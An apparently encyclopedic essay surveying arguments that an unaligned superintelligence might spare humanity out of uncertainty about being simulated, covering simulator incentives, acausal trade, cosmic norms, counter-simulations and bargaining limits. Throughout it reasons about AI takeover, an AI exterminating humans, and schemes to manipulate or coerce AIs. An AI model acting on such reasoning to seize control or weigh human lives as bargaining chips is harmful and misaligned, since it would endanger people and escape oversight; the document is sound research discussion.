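Whether a paperclip maximizer would do this research depends on how much it could save by knowing the answer. Suppose it has 1,000 galaxies and plans to use 5 percent of them for defense, but would need only 1 percent if its rivals were peaceful. Learning that they were peaceful would save it 40 galaxies. A study that used up one galaxy would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 40 chance of giving that answer. One defender of the post compared the simulations to the long-range bombers the United States sent to photograph Japan in the Second World War.

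The AI might still find a way to get the same information with less computation. A commenter noted that engineers simulate cars and airplanes without modeling every molecule. A simulator that only wanted to know what AI humans would build could leave out irrelevant details, such as butterflies, and run far more simulations with the same computing power, perhaps with no conscious beings in them. Another commenter replied that our world may already be a simplified simulation, in which only brains are modeled in much detail and the rest is just detailed enough to seem real to them. This commenter guessed that simulating one brain might take a trillion calculations per second, or perhaps a hundred times that. At the higher figure, simulating the 10,000 people most involved in building AI would take about 10¹⁸ calculations per second, which is within reach of today's fastest supercomputers.

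This makes the study look feasible, but it may undermine the conclusion that we are in it. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that efficient simulations might contain no conscious observers, in which case anyone who is conscious is outside them. Physics doesn't help much to decide the matter either. They count the world's complexity as evidence for their view, because the simulator needs an accurate model, but also the simplicity of its laws, because simple laws take little computation. They admit that these two points are in tension.

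It may also be possible to predict mature superintelligences without simulating their origins. Miller and Turchin suggest that game theory might make them all predictable to each other, and one critic thought an AI facing an unknown opponent would do better to build weapons and study advanced game theory. But using game theory to predict how a rival will pursue its goals requires knowing those goals. Even the rivals in Yvain's story need to know each other's values to protect them.

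A rival's makers could solve this problem by giving it a goal that is easy to guess. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed that humans build an AI that wants alien superintelligences to make a "cookie", an object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. An alien that could not work out which file the AI wanted could make a septillion different ones using few resources. The alien could then trade with the AI without simulating humans, but only if the AI's designers had planned for this. Research on a rival's origins would be more useful if its makers had lost control of it.

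Miller and Turchin accept that intelligent life could be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that a paperclip maximizer would expect to meet no other civilizations and have no reason to spend resources on defense. It could still have a reason to trade with civilizations it never meets. Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, distinguishes civilizations that an AI meets from those it can only infer, and considers how its behavior could affect both. But fewer AIs will do the research if such trade is their only reason for it, because that reason applies only to AIs that care what happens in places they cannot reach.

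### Whether most observers are in such simulations

Even if some AIs do this research, most people like us could be outside their simulations. Bostrom writes in *AI creation and the cosmic host* that very advanced agents can presumably run vast numbers of simulations of human-like histories. They could do so for many purposes besides studying rivals. One commenter suggested that a civilization might simulate others to see how they approach philosophy. The commenter found this more plausible than simulating them to learn about rival superintelligences, because humans probably aren't clever enough to invent one that the simulator hasn't already thought of.

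The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks that simulations of any kind are less probable than ordinary worlds before considering the evidence, and that his own evidence is more likely in an ordinary world, so he concludes that he is very probably not in a simulation. Miller and Turchin also mention a problem that would affect any argument from counting. If the universe is infinite, there may be infinitely many people like us both inside and outside such simulations, so it is unclear what it means to say that most of them are inside.

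### Where the simulation would stop

Matolcsi's simulators want to see what an AI does after it takes over. Miller and Turchin's simulator would probably stop around the takeover, because a simulated superintelligence might find a way to harm the real world. Continuing would also take a lot of computing. If the superintelligence converted its planet into computers, the simulator would have to reproduce everything they computed. Real superintelligences of a similar kind might also treat the simulation as a hostile act. Simulating the humans and inferring how their AI would behave would be safer and take less computing.

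Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* raises a similar concern about danger and recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. That advice is for humans who are unsure whether they can control their own machine. A paperclip maximizer with thousands of galaxies should be able to contain a newly built AI much more easily, so the resources required may be a stronger reason to stop than the danger.

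Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they never build one. It might end sooner if humans guarantee what kind they will build, since the simulator would have little left to learn. Nobody inside could observe this prediction coming true, but if an AI took over and the world carried on, that would be evidence against it. They also predict glitches that don't affect which AI humans build, so someone at OpenAI should be less likely to notice one than someone at a malaria charity. This is difficult to test, because people at OpenAI would also see no glitches if there weren't any.

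An AI that is still running after its takeover has some evidence that it isn't in a study of rivals. If it previously thought it had a 50 percent chance of being in one, and such studies always stop at the takeover, that probability should fall to zero.

| Where the AI is | Credence before the takeover | Credence if it is still running |
|---|---|---|
| Study of rivals | 50% | 0% |
| Friendly simulation | 30% | 60% |
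| Base reality | 20% | 40% |

The AI is now more confident in both possibilities, that it is in base reality and that friendly simulators are watching. The odds between them are still 3 to 2, so its reason to spare humans is as strong as before. It should conclude that it has escaped the simulators only if it thinks friendly ones would have stopped at the same time.

These simulators might also have reason to stop at the takeover, since they would face some of the same dangers and costs. If every simulator stopped there, an AI that was still running would know it was in base reality and had nothing to gain by pleasing a simulator. Matolcsi's proposal reduces this problem by requiring an early commitment, so his simulators never have to run a mature superintelligence. But a paperclip maximizer could also watch a young AI for a while after the takeover, and it might need to. A commenter objected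 that AIs would keep changing long after the simulation stopped, and compared the research to studying human psychology by looking at single-celled organisms. A young AI that has just taken over therefore can't be sure that the study is over.

### Why this simulator is indifferent

While the study is running, the simulator has a good reason not to interfere, because it wants to know what real civilizations and their AIs will do. If it gave an AI ten planets for being kind, or visibly punished one for killing people, that AI's later behavior would be a misleading guide to AIs that were not rewarded or punished.

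The simulator could hand out rewards after its last observation without distorting the results. Even if simulated AIs expected this and behaved better, real AIs with the same evidence would expect it too, so the study would still describe them accurately. But a paperclip maximizer has no reason to give rewards. It doesn't care whether humans survive, and it could not turn any planets it gave away into paperclips. It has no reason to punish an AI for sparing humans either. This simulator is therefore indifferent and gives the AI no reason to choose either way.

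The simulator also has no reason to stop an AI from wondering whether it is in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) rejected the worry, raised in the New York Times, that a simulation will end if those inside discover what it is. A commenter on Miller and Turchin's post argued that influential people in real civilizations may also come to believe, wrongly but reasonably, that they are in simulations, and that this may affect the AI they build. This matters especially for research on rivals, because a simulator who wanted accurate results would need to let simulated people have the same suspicions.

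Miller and Turchin, in *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, tried to give their simulator a reason to intervene. They asked it to keep simulating humanity and make people more intelligent. In return, humans could look for its blind spots, test its plans and give it practice in diplomacy before it met real aliens. One reader pointed out that, to leave the study's results intact, any help would have to stay in "dark corners" that scientists and journalists never document. The simulator might secretly help a few people, but a reward large enough to influence an AI that has just conquered the Earth would be much harder to hide.

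### Trading with the real rival, or putting pressure on it

A simulator might want to use its results to influence the rivals it studies. In the simplest case, the two sides make an acausal trade, each relying on a perfect copy of the other's brain, as in Slate Star Codex's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). A statistical survey of possible rivals would not be enough for this, because each side needs an accurate model of the particular rival it is trading with.

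Soares raised a similar difficulty for humans who hope to trade with the AI that defeated them in another branch of history. Some AIs might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and the surviving humans would struggle to work out which AI had killed their counterparts. Matolcsi replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that this doesn't apply to his simulations, because the simulators reward the AI they are simulating and don't have to guess what an AI in another branch wants.

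The simulator could also use copies to put pressure on a real AI. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes an AI whose goals refer to the cause of what it observes. For example, its designers might tell it to obey whoever is typing its instructions, assuming this will always be its programmers. A distant superintelligence could then simulate so many similar AIs that the real one concluded it was probably one of them. The real AI would then think the distant superintelligence was most likely typing its instructions, and might start obeying it. Yudkowsky thinks designers should avoid this kind of contest with a superintelligence if they possibly can.

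A rival that gained this influence would mostly want things for itself, such as territory or a promise not to fight. Humans would benefit only if the rival, or someone it traded with, cared about them. One of Miller and Turchin's commenters thought an unaligned AI might simulate people to create material for blackmail, which would give it a reason to harm the people it simulated.

Under Bostrom's proposal, even a little concern for humans could matter. In his example, an AI has 100 billion galaxies, and getting every independent alien superintelligence to make a cookie would be worth 10 percent of its main goal. To persuade 1 percent of them, it would give up as much as 0.1 percent of its galaxies, or 100 million. (Bostrom gives the figure as a billion, which is ten times what his formula yields.) If the aliens capture only 1 percent of that value, only 1 percent of them care about humans,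 and those give that concern only 1 percent of the weight in what they ask for, humans would still get 100 galaxies. But an ordinary paperclip maximizer might never make such a deal, because Bostrom notes that it might value only paperclips it had made itself. He therefore wants designers to add a goal that other superintelligences can help to satisfy.

### Whether the idea should change anyone's behavior

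Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had described much the same hypothesis before Miller and Turchin published theirs, but he called it "a big pile of speculation that I don't take very seriously". When they asked him why, he said he would act about the same way whether or not it was true. A simulation is most useful if it works like base reality, so the same actions are usually sensible in both.

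Tallinn gave similar advice at the end of his talk. If the simulators care about the results, people in a simulation can influence the simulators' world through their actions. Some of their copies may also be in base reality, where their choices matter enormously. He quoted Michael Vassar's remark that a person who thinks he is Napoleon should behave like Napoleon, even if he knows most people who think so are in mental institutions, because so much depends on his actions if he is right.

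Some commenters thought the hypothesis could still change what people ought to do. One argued that if humanity will almost certainly die out in base reality anyway, even a small chance of escaping a simulation, or negotiating with its owners, could be worth more than trying to prevent extinction. An AI about to take over could reason the same way. Whether or not it spared any humans, it could offer the simulator a full account of its goals, which the simulation is meant to reveal.

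## What an AI could infer about its simulators' wishes

The many-gods objection assumes that possible simulators want incompatible things and that an AI cannot tell which kind it is dealing with. If powerful agents tended to agree with one another, the AI could work out what its simulators wanted without knowing who they were. It could also look for evidence in its world, such as how much people suffer and what they have promised to do for the AI. Either approach would be a better guide than considering whichever simulators come to mind first.

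### The cosmic host

In his 2024 draft *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom uses "cosmic host" for the entity or group whose preferences and agreements prevail across the cosmos. Its members might be superintelligences, civilizations that span galaxies, simulators or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. We may be in a simulation, the universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations, and there may be other universes.

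The members of the host might be in conflict, act independently or act as one. Bostrom lists several ways they could come to agree. Advanced civilizations might converge on the same values once they had AI advisers and could redesign themselves. Members could also develop norms through contact, as people do, or coordinate without ever meeting by acting on predictions of one another's choices. Even two members at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

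Simulators might agree in a way that is bad for humans. Bostrom suggests that almost all alignment failures, in any civilization, might happen to produce AIs with similar goals. If those AIs made up most of the host, they might prefer that humans fail too, since that would add another AI with similar goals. The many-gods objection would then be wrong that simulators disagree, but the AI would still have no reason to show mercy.

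If alignment failures lead to many competing goals instead, Bostrom expects the host to favor AIs that cooperate and are easy to satisfy. He thinks human values are easy to satisfy because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, while a paperclip maximizer would value the two equally.

It is less clear that a cooperative AI would have to spare its creators. Bostrom wants AIs to be "good cosmic citizens", which respect the host's norms and the interests of its members, and he ranks present-day humans well below those members. Humans would be protected if some of those members cared about them, which he thinks is possible. He also gives the example of a passenger who wants the window of a sleeping compartment closed when everyone else wants it open. The passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his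 way. An AI that appears on an inhabited planet is in a similar position, so it may have a moral reason to respect the inhabitants' wishes. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence may act on moral reasons only if it has moral motives. The host could influence a paperclip maximizer only by affecting how many paperclips there are.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique posted on LessWrong in 2026, distinguishes norms from domination. Norms last because several agents expect each other to follow them, and enforce them or show restraint in return. A rule is domination if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. Superintelligences might therefore develop norms among themselves, but an AI that had defeated humans would have no such relationship with them, so a third party would have to protect the humans. The critique gives a possible example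 of such protection, a norm against contaminating moons where simple life exists.

The critique also describes advanced civilizations that might not enforce any norms, because they hide, refuse to interfere, or shut down for billions of years until the universe is cold enough for more efficient computing. This weakens the case for norms that everyone in the cosmos has to respect. The objection matters less to an AI worried about simulators, since civilizations that take no interest in others are unlikely to simulate them. The critique also argues that distant civilizations can hardly check whether others are keeping their commitments, but simulators can watch everything that happens in their own simulation.

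### A circle of good behavior

In his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom had already suggested how simulators might come to reward the same conduct. If civilizations run simulations inside simulations, none of them can be sure that it is in base reality. Each has to consider that its own simulators may reward or punish it, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the civilization in base reality therefore has a reason to behave well, which gives everyone in its simulations a further reason to do the same, and so on in a virtuous circle.

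Simulators have complete power over the beings they simulate, and after a takeover an AI has similar power over its creators. If simulators judge others by how they treat the weak, killing those creators would count against the AI. This reasoning applies more naturally to humans than the idea of good cosmic citizenship does.

But the circle could support other kinds of behavior equally well. Suppose that a civilization must give up 1 planet to reward mercy, and that each civilization thinks it has a 50 percent chance of being in a simulation. If every civilization rewards mercy, and also gives 10 planets to any simulated civilization that does the same, each can expect 5 planets in return for the 1 it gives up. If none does, a civilization that starts rewarding mercy gives up a planet and gets nothing. Both situations are stable, and so is one in which everyone rewards ruthlessness. The AI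 would still need evidence about which of these situations it was in.

The Slate Star Codex post *The Hour I First Believed* offers a reason for the strong to protect the weak. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) explains that the post imagines superintelligences in separate universes that each adopt a compromise between all their values. Suppose someone who can predict your choices tosses a coin. On heads he asks you for $5, and on tails he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Anyone designing an AI before the toss would want it to pay on heads, because it would then gain almost $500,000 on average. Similarly, before knowing how powerful it will be, a superintelligence would want the strong to help the weak.

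An updateless AI might find this persuasive, but the weak agent it imagines being could be another AI rather than a human. Heinen says the pact's members would also care about mortals who might one day contribute their intelligence to it. Humans whose AI has already taken over may have little left to contribute.

Heinen's main practical objection is that the superintelligences would need perfect simulations of each other. A small error would grow until each was negotiating with a simulation that no longer resembled the real superintelligence, and neither could observe the other's universe to check.

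### Critch's norm of consent

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that agents do not need simulations to reach such agreements, because they can reason about each other instead. He appeals to a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone follows some norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the agents will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. It then follows that they do follow it:

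1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is also provable. In symbols, □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*).
3. By assumption, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Step 4 is now proven, so □(□*x* → *x*).
6. Steps 3 and 5 together give *x*.

The proof works for any norm that the agents are disposed to follow in this way, including one that lets them take whatever weaker beings cannot defend, so Critch needs a separate argument about which norms to expect. A reader who reviewed the post also doubted that the method would work far beyond simple games, partly because searching for proofs can take an impractical amount of computation.

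Critch's best guess is a norm of respecting boundaries, which include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways that those on the other side consent to. He expects many civilizations to share this norm because moral beings could not exist or function without boundaries. For example, he thinks aliens should get our consent in some form before they visit Earth.

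A norm against visiting the Earth without permission would presumably also rule out turning it into paperclips, so Critch's proposal covers sparing humans more clearly than Bostrom's does. But Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, and he warns readers not to expect a solution to AI safety.

The reviewer gave two reasons for doubt. The usual argument for being nice to others is that they will then be nice to you, which is less persuasive to an agent with little to fear. It is also unclear who counts as "others". Humans might not be advanced enough, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as norm-breakers.

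The 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* approaches the question through coordination games. Two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't agreed on a place will probably both go to the Eiffel Tower, because each expects the other to make the obvious choice. The essay suggests that very different civilizations, if all were trying to give the most common answer, would often agree on simple moral questions, such as whether lying is bad, other things being equal.

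A commenter on *Schelling Goodness* objected that a civilization happy to steal from outsiders would want to ask separately whether it is bad to steal from one's own group and whether it is bad to steal from outsiders. It might expect general agreement that the first is bad and the second is good. Questions about killing could be split in the same way, and humans would then be safe only if the simulators thought humans belonged to the AI's group. Even if the simulators all agreed that killing humans was bad, they might not devote any resources to rewarding an AI that refrained from it.

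### Suffering as evidence about simulators

An AI might instead judge its simulators by the world they had made. In philosophy of religion, the problem of evil is the difficulty of explaining why there is so much suffering if an all-powerful, all-knowing and good God exists. *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) raises the same problem for simulators. Schwitzgebel puts the chance that we are in a simulation at 0.1 to 1 percent, but argues that if we are, our simulators either could not prevent the Holocaust or preferred not to. He finds the second more likely, because anyone able to create a world can probably adjust it, and giving Hitler a heart attack would have been a very small change. He concludes that our simulators would be cruel or, at best, grossly irresponsible.

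Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, thinks such simulators are unlikely. He argues that a civilization has to be highly cooperative before it can simulate a world, that cooperation requires altruism, and that cooperative societies tend to extend moral concern to more and more beings. As evidence for the last point, he cites the abolition of slavery, the spread of women's suffrage and the growth of animal rights. He infers that simulators would probably care about the people they simulate and would not make them suffer pointlessly. Since people do suffer pointlessly, he concludes that we are probably not in a simulation. His argument is about civilizations with a long history of cooperation, so it gives little reason to expect kindness from an unaligned AI that simulates possible rivals.

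Schwitzgebel and Facal draw different conclusions from the same fact because they expect different things of simulators. Suppose caring simulators are only a tenth as likely as careless simulators or unguided nature to produce a world with this much suffering. The table shows how two observers should change their minds, one who expected caring simulators and one who expected careless ones.

| Where the observer is | Expected caring simulators: before | After | Expected careless simulators: before | After |
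|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring simulation | 45% | 7.6% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Careless simulation | 5% | 8.4% | 45% | 47.1% |
| Base reality | 50% | 84.0% | 50% | 52.4% |

The first observer becomes much more confident of being in base reality, as Facal recommends. The second still thinks it is almost as likely to be in a simulation as not, but is nearly certain that any simulators are careless, as Schwitzgebel fears.

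For both observers, the odds of being in a caring simulation rather than base reality fall to a tenth of what they were. This matters to an AI if caring simulators would reward it for sparing humans and careless ones would do nothing. Suppose the reward is 10 planets and sparing humans in base reality means giving up 1. An AI with the first observer's expectations would initially expect to gain 4.5 planets and lose 0.5 by sparing humans, so it would spare them. After taking suffering into account, it would expect to gain 0.76 planets and lose 0.84, so it would take the Earth.

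However, simulators who reward mercy can still allow suffering in a simulation. Matolcsi's simulators, for example, need worlds realistic enough to fool an AI. Facal considers similar simulators, who allow suffering because what they learn, such as how to prevent a pandemic, does even more good in their own world. He replies that they could have simulated people who feel nothing, and that it is more likely that we aren't in a simulation.

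Suffering tells an AI less about its simulators' wishes than it would tell us, because the people the AI sees might be simulated without feeling anything. A person with a toothache knows her pain is real. An AI can see her complain and go to the dentist, but an unconscious simulation of her might behave the same way. Simulators who hated suffering could therefore show the AI a world that appeared to be full of it. If they showed it exactly the history it would see in base reality, the apparent suffering would be no evidence against them, and the AI should keep the probabilities it started with.

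Simulators might also have excuses for allowing real suffering. Philosophy Bear, a pseudonymous blogger, imagines a simulator whose computing budget depends on research that a blissful world would ruin. She can either create people whose lives are good on the whole, perhaps with an afterlife for those who suffered most, or create nobody. Some people would not think this excuses her, but it makes the world we see more compatible with a simulator who has a conscience.

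### What a promise is evidence of

If humans keep control of their AI, whoever later simulates our time will probably have values descended from ours. Philosophy Bear concludes that human conduct is evidence about our simulators and describes our situation as "a kind of ethics exam at the end of history". An AI could use the same evidence by looking at how people have treated those in their power and at the promises that Nelson and Matolcsi have published.

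Any accurate simulation of our time would contain those promises, whoever was running it. An unaligned AI simulating our time to study possible rivals would reproduce Matolcsi's post along with the rest of the internet. Reading the post can therefore make an AI more confident that humans' descendants would reward mercy if they are the simulators, but it cannot show that they are.

In an earlier example, an AI would spare humans only if at least a third of the simulations run by humanity's descendants rewarded mercy. Suppose it initially estimates that one in ten would. The promise would raise that estimate to a third only if it were 4.5 times as likely to appear in a history whose winners later reward mercy as in one whose winners don't.

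A forum post is probably weaker evidence. Its author can easily make a promise and break it without penalty, and may have no say in what a civilization spanning galaxies eventually does. If similar posts appeared in 90 percent of the histories that led to rewards and 60 percent of those that didn't, the AI's estimate of the chance of a reward would rise only from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Promises would be stronger evidence if many people made them, or if governments passed laws or set aside resources to carry them out.

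The winners may also lack some of the reasons that led people to make the promise. Bostrom remarks that a civilization's self-interested reasons for following cosmic norms may depend on uncertainty that disappears as it learns more. People who make the promise today do not know whether humanity will win. The winners will know that it did, and nobody in their own world will need saving from the AI they promised to reward. Even if the promise was sincere, and regardless of whether it binds them, the AI has to predict whether they will still care about people in futures that went differently. They might still have a selfish reason to keep the promise if they suspected that they were themselves in a simulation and being watched by their simulators.

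Facal's account of moral progress could make the AI more optimistic, since descendants with wider sympathies might be more willing to give planets to a strange mind that had behaved well. But they might also be more reluctant to simulate the takeover. Facal expects a benevolent civilization to avoid creating worlds with pointless suffering, and Nelson foresaw a similar obstacle. Making the simulated humans unconscious would remove part of this difficulty, but the winners would still have to create an AI that could think about its simulators, and stop it if it chose wrongly.

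## Counter-simulations and rival offers

If humanity's descendants run simulations that reward AIs for sparing humans, an AI that wins can run its own simulations in response. Lucius Bushnaq described how in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. After taking over the universe and wiping out humanity, the AI simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI, and lets the new AIs in them do as they please. A new AI that suspects it is in a simulation then has to consider that its own future self may be running it, in which case killing humans brings no penalty. These counter-simulations can be short and crude, because they only have to fool an AI that has just come to power.

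### How many counter-simulations the AI needs

Suppose humanity wins with probability *p* and then runs *s* simulated takeovers. Otherwise the AI wins, so there is one real takeover, and the AI later adds *n* simulated ones. If a young AI judges its chances by counting takeovers, its credence in friendly simulators is

*p*′ = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(*n* + 1))

Solving for the number of counter-simulations gives

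*n* + 1 = *s* × (*p* / *p*′) × (1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)

When *p* and *p*′ are both small, the last fraction is close to 1, so the AI needs about *s* × *p* / *p*′ counter-simulations, which is Bushnaq's figure.

If humanity has a 1 percent chance of winning and would then run a million simulations, the AI needs about 10 million counter-simulations (1,000,000 × 0.01 / 0.001) to lower its earlier self's credence in friendly simulators to 0.1 percent. The exact formula gives 10.09 million.

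| Counter-simulations | Credence in friendly simulation | Credence in counter-simulation | Credence in base reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 10,100 | 50% | 50% | 0.005% |
| 10.09 million | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.00001% |

The AI wins 99 times as often as humanity, so about 10,100 counter-simulations are enough to match humanity's million. Bushnaq calls this a gross spending advantage. He adds that the AI may be much more confident than humans are that humanity never had a chance, which would make *p* even smaller.

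### Paying the copies

An older self that offers no reward, like an indifferent simulator, doesn't change the odds between a friendly simulation and base reality. In every row of the table, a friendly simulation is about 10,100 times as probable as base reality. For a paperclip maximizer, a reward of 10 planets therefore still favors mercy by about 100,000 to 1, however many counter-simulations its older self runs.

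Bushnaq argues that the young AI has reason to go ahead because an AI that does so ends up with a universe full of resources. But a simulated copy gets only a simulated universe. It might still go ahead if it thought its choice also determined what the original did. In that case, it should think its choice also determines what happens in the friendly simulations, which would give it 100,000 planets on average for the one it gave up. Counter-simulations without rewards would work better on a cruder AI that acted only on the possibility it found most probable.

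Matolcsi answered that most of the resources the AI needs would go to rewarding the copies that took the Earth, not to running the simulations. The AI would have to offer those copies more than humanity offers for mercy, so the two would be bidding against each other. In the bottom row, each copy expects 0.1 percent of 10 planets, or 0.01 planets, for mercy and would need slightly more than that for taking the Earth. Across 10 million copies, that totals about 100,000 planets. With only 10,100 counter-simulations, the AI would have to give each copy 10 planets, so in either case it would give away about 100,000 planets to save one.

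The AI could outbid humanity if humanity's offer were small. At these odds, humanity has to offer more than 99 planets in total, over all its simulations, before mercy is worth one planet to the AI. If it offers between 99 and 198, the AI can cancel the offer by giving its copies less than one planet in total. Above 198, canceling the offer would take more than one planet, which is more than the Earth is worth to the AI. Matolcsi expects humans to be hard to outbid, since some of them would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give two planets for one.

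This assumes that a planet given to a copy is lost to the giver. A paperclip maximizer that doesn't care who makes the paperclips loses nothing by giving planets to its copies, because they will cover the planets with paperclips too. But the copies don't care who makes the paperclips either, so they won't see the planets as a reward. To influence them, the older AI would have to leave planets bare whenever a copy showed mercy, which would be a threat rather than a bid.

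An AI that has already won cannot change what it did during its takeover by running counter-simulations, so its reason for running them is also unclear. A causal reasoner would run them only if it had committed to doing so beforehand. An updateless AI might run them, but Bushnaq doubts that it would need to. He thinks a paperclip maximizer with a good decision theory would choose the policy associated with the most paperclips, regardless of how many copies anyone ran. It would consider only how likely humans were to win and how many extra paperclips they would provide.

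### Whether humans would keep bidding

Humans can win the auction only if the survivors still want to hand over what they bid. Matolcsi worries that after a million safe years he will be a total utilitarian who thinks 10 planets are too many to give up for one. He wants to make a commitment now that will bind his future self. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied that this was just one agent yelling at another. A child might vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore the vow.

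Matolcsi thought the adult would probably keep the vow if it required only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. Dai answered that this fraction seems trivial to people today because they soon run out of useful things to buy, but that it would matter more to future utilitarians, who could turn every extra galaxy into something they valued.

Another commenter suggested that a young AI would not know whether the winners would keep their promise and would put the chance at one half. An offer of 10 planets would then have an expected value of 5, which is still more than one. The winners could offset much greater doubt by offering more planets, if they had enough.

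### An AI that mainly wants to survive

Matolcsi had already considered a form of counter-simulation in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where he discussed AIs that care only about their own survival or about finishing some large but limited task. Such an AI has little use for one more planet, so he thinks humans could ask for much more than the Earth. They could ask the AI to build a successor that shares human values, with a safeguard to protect the original AI, and then hand over power to it.

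In his simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive or to finish its task. One that kept power but spared humans would have a 50 percent chance, and one that harmed them unnecessarily would have at most a 25 percent chance. He also promises to rescue and reward an AI that could have schemed against its makers but let them align it, so that his offer doesn't encourage takeovers.

The AI might do better by conquering the universe, simulating its younger self many times and granting every copy eternal life. Matolcsi doesn't know whether the AI would choose this over handing the universe to humans, but he thinks it would still gain by leaving humans alive.

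Suppose a young AI is 80 percent confident that its older self is simulating it and 20 percent confident that humans are. Sparing humans raises its chance of survival in the human simulations from 25 to 50 percent, or by 5 percentage points overall. Its older self rewards copies for conquering the universe, which they can do without taking the Earth. Handing over power to humans would add another 10 points, but could lose the AI the 80 points its older self offers. Counter-simulations here give the AI a reason to keep power but no reason to kill anyone.

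### The bargaining bound

Bushnaq's more general objection is that simulations can't get humans a better deal than ordinary bargaining would. He imagines that Alice and Bob could fight over a chocolate pie, and that Alice would almost certainly win. They might instead agree that Alice gets nearly all of the pie and Bob gets a sliver. If Bob's chance of winning is *p*, Bushnaq puts Bob's share at O(*p*), which here means it shrinks roughly in proportion to *p*. The share would still shrink in the same way if Bob could simulate Alice many times whenever he won.

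The same limit follows from the expected cost of the deal. If sparing humans costs the AI *c*, and humans win with probability *p*, the AI accepts only if

*p* × (humanity's payment) > (1 − *p*) × *c*

For a small *p*, humans have to give up about *c* / *p*. At a 1 percent chance of winning, they give up 99 planets for each planet they save, whether they divide the offer among a million simulations or make it all in one. Even if they give up everything they have, they can't get more than about 1 percent of the universe in return.

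Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that humans should not be able to cheat an AI out of more than this. Matolcsi agreed in theory, if the AI reasons ideally, but replied that he only wanted to trade part of humanity's small share. One percent of the universe is far more than the Earth. Bushnaq did not know whether the share would keep humanity alive for an hour, a year or a billion years. That depends on how small *p* is and how much the AI loses by waiting.

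### Other buyers

Soares raised a different problem in his comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Agents other than humans who win elsewhere might also offer an AI something for a planet. In another world where alignment failed, an AI that wants staples might offer to turn two of its own planets into paperclips if a paperclip maximizer turned one planet into staples. It could offer this as an acausal trade, without running a simulation. Soares expects most rival offers to come from agents who are not simulators.

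Such offers increase what the AI gives up by sparing the Earth. If someone else will trade 2 planets for any planet, keeping the Earth for humans means giving up 2 planets instead of 1. In the original calculation, where friendly simulators offered 10 planets, the credence in them that the AI needed to spare humans would rise from 9 percent to about 17 percent. But if the other party can trade for only a few planets, the AI can give it barren ones and leave the Earth alone, since any planet can be made into staples.

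The staple AI also needs a reason to offer two planets for one. Soares suggests that the two AIs' worlds may have different weights, so that a planet in one counts for more than a planet in the other. But if each AI values its product in proportion to the weighted number made, they can't both gain. Suppose a planet in the staple AI's world has weight *v* and one in the paperclip maximizer's world has weight *w*. The paperclip maximizer gains only if 2*v* is greater than *w*, and the staple AI only if *w* is greater than 2*v*.

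The deal can work if the staple AI values its last two planets less than its earlier ones. Many humans have such preferences, which is why Matolcsi expects them to give up 10 planets in exchange for one. The most serious rival bidders would therefore be AIs that want a little of something in many places. An AI trained on human writing might have goals like that, so Matolcsi's point about linear values does not rule out every rival.

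A buyer could also want the people without the planet. Soares thinks the AI is more likely to record everyone's brain state and sell copies to aliens it meets, which would still let it use the Earth for paperclips. He warns that buyers with no particular kindness toward humans might change the people they bought to suit their own tastes.

### What the 75 quantum events measure

Soares's argument that survivors may have too little to offer depends on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of history and each branch has a weight, or measure. An event with even odds splits a branch into two, each with half its weight. Survivors who needed 75 such events to go their way must therefore offer about 4 × 10²² stars for each star they want in the other branches. Soares takes this to be about all the stars they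 could own. He chose 75 to mark that threshold, not to estimate the odds.

A person who thinks humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving may still believe that survivors are this rare. She may be unsure whether alignment is easy enough for a civilization like ours to manage. If it is, almost every branch succeeds, and if it isn't, almost every branch fails. Her 20 percent is then how likely she thinks it is that alignment is easy enough, rather than the share of branches that survive.

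The answer also depends on when the branches split. If people can already hear the AI's factories approaching, almost none of the branches that split from theirs a minute ago will survive. Branches that separated 50 years earlier had time to produce different people and choices, and Soares thinks 75 quantum events over that period could very likely have saved a doomed Earth. But the earlier a surviving branch split off, the less its people may care about us in particular, and the more failed civilizations they may want to help. He guessed that, starting from 2024, saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 events.

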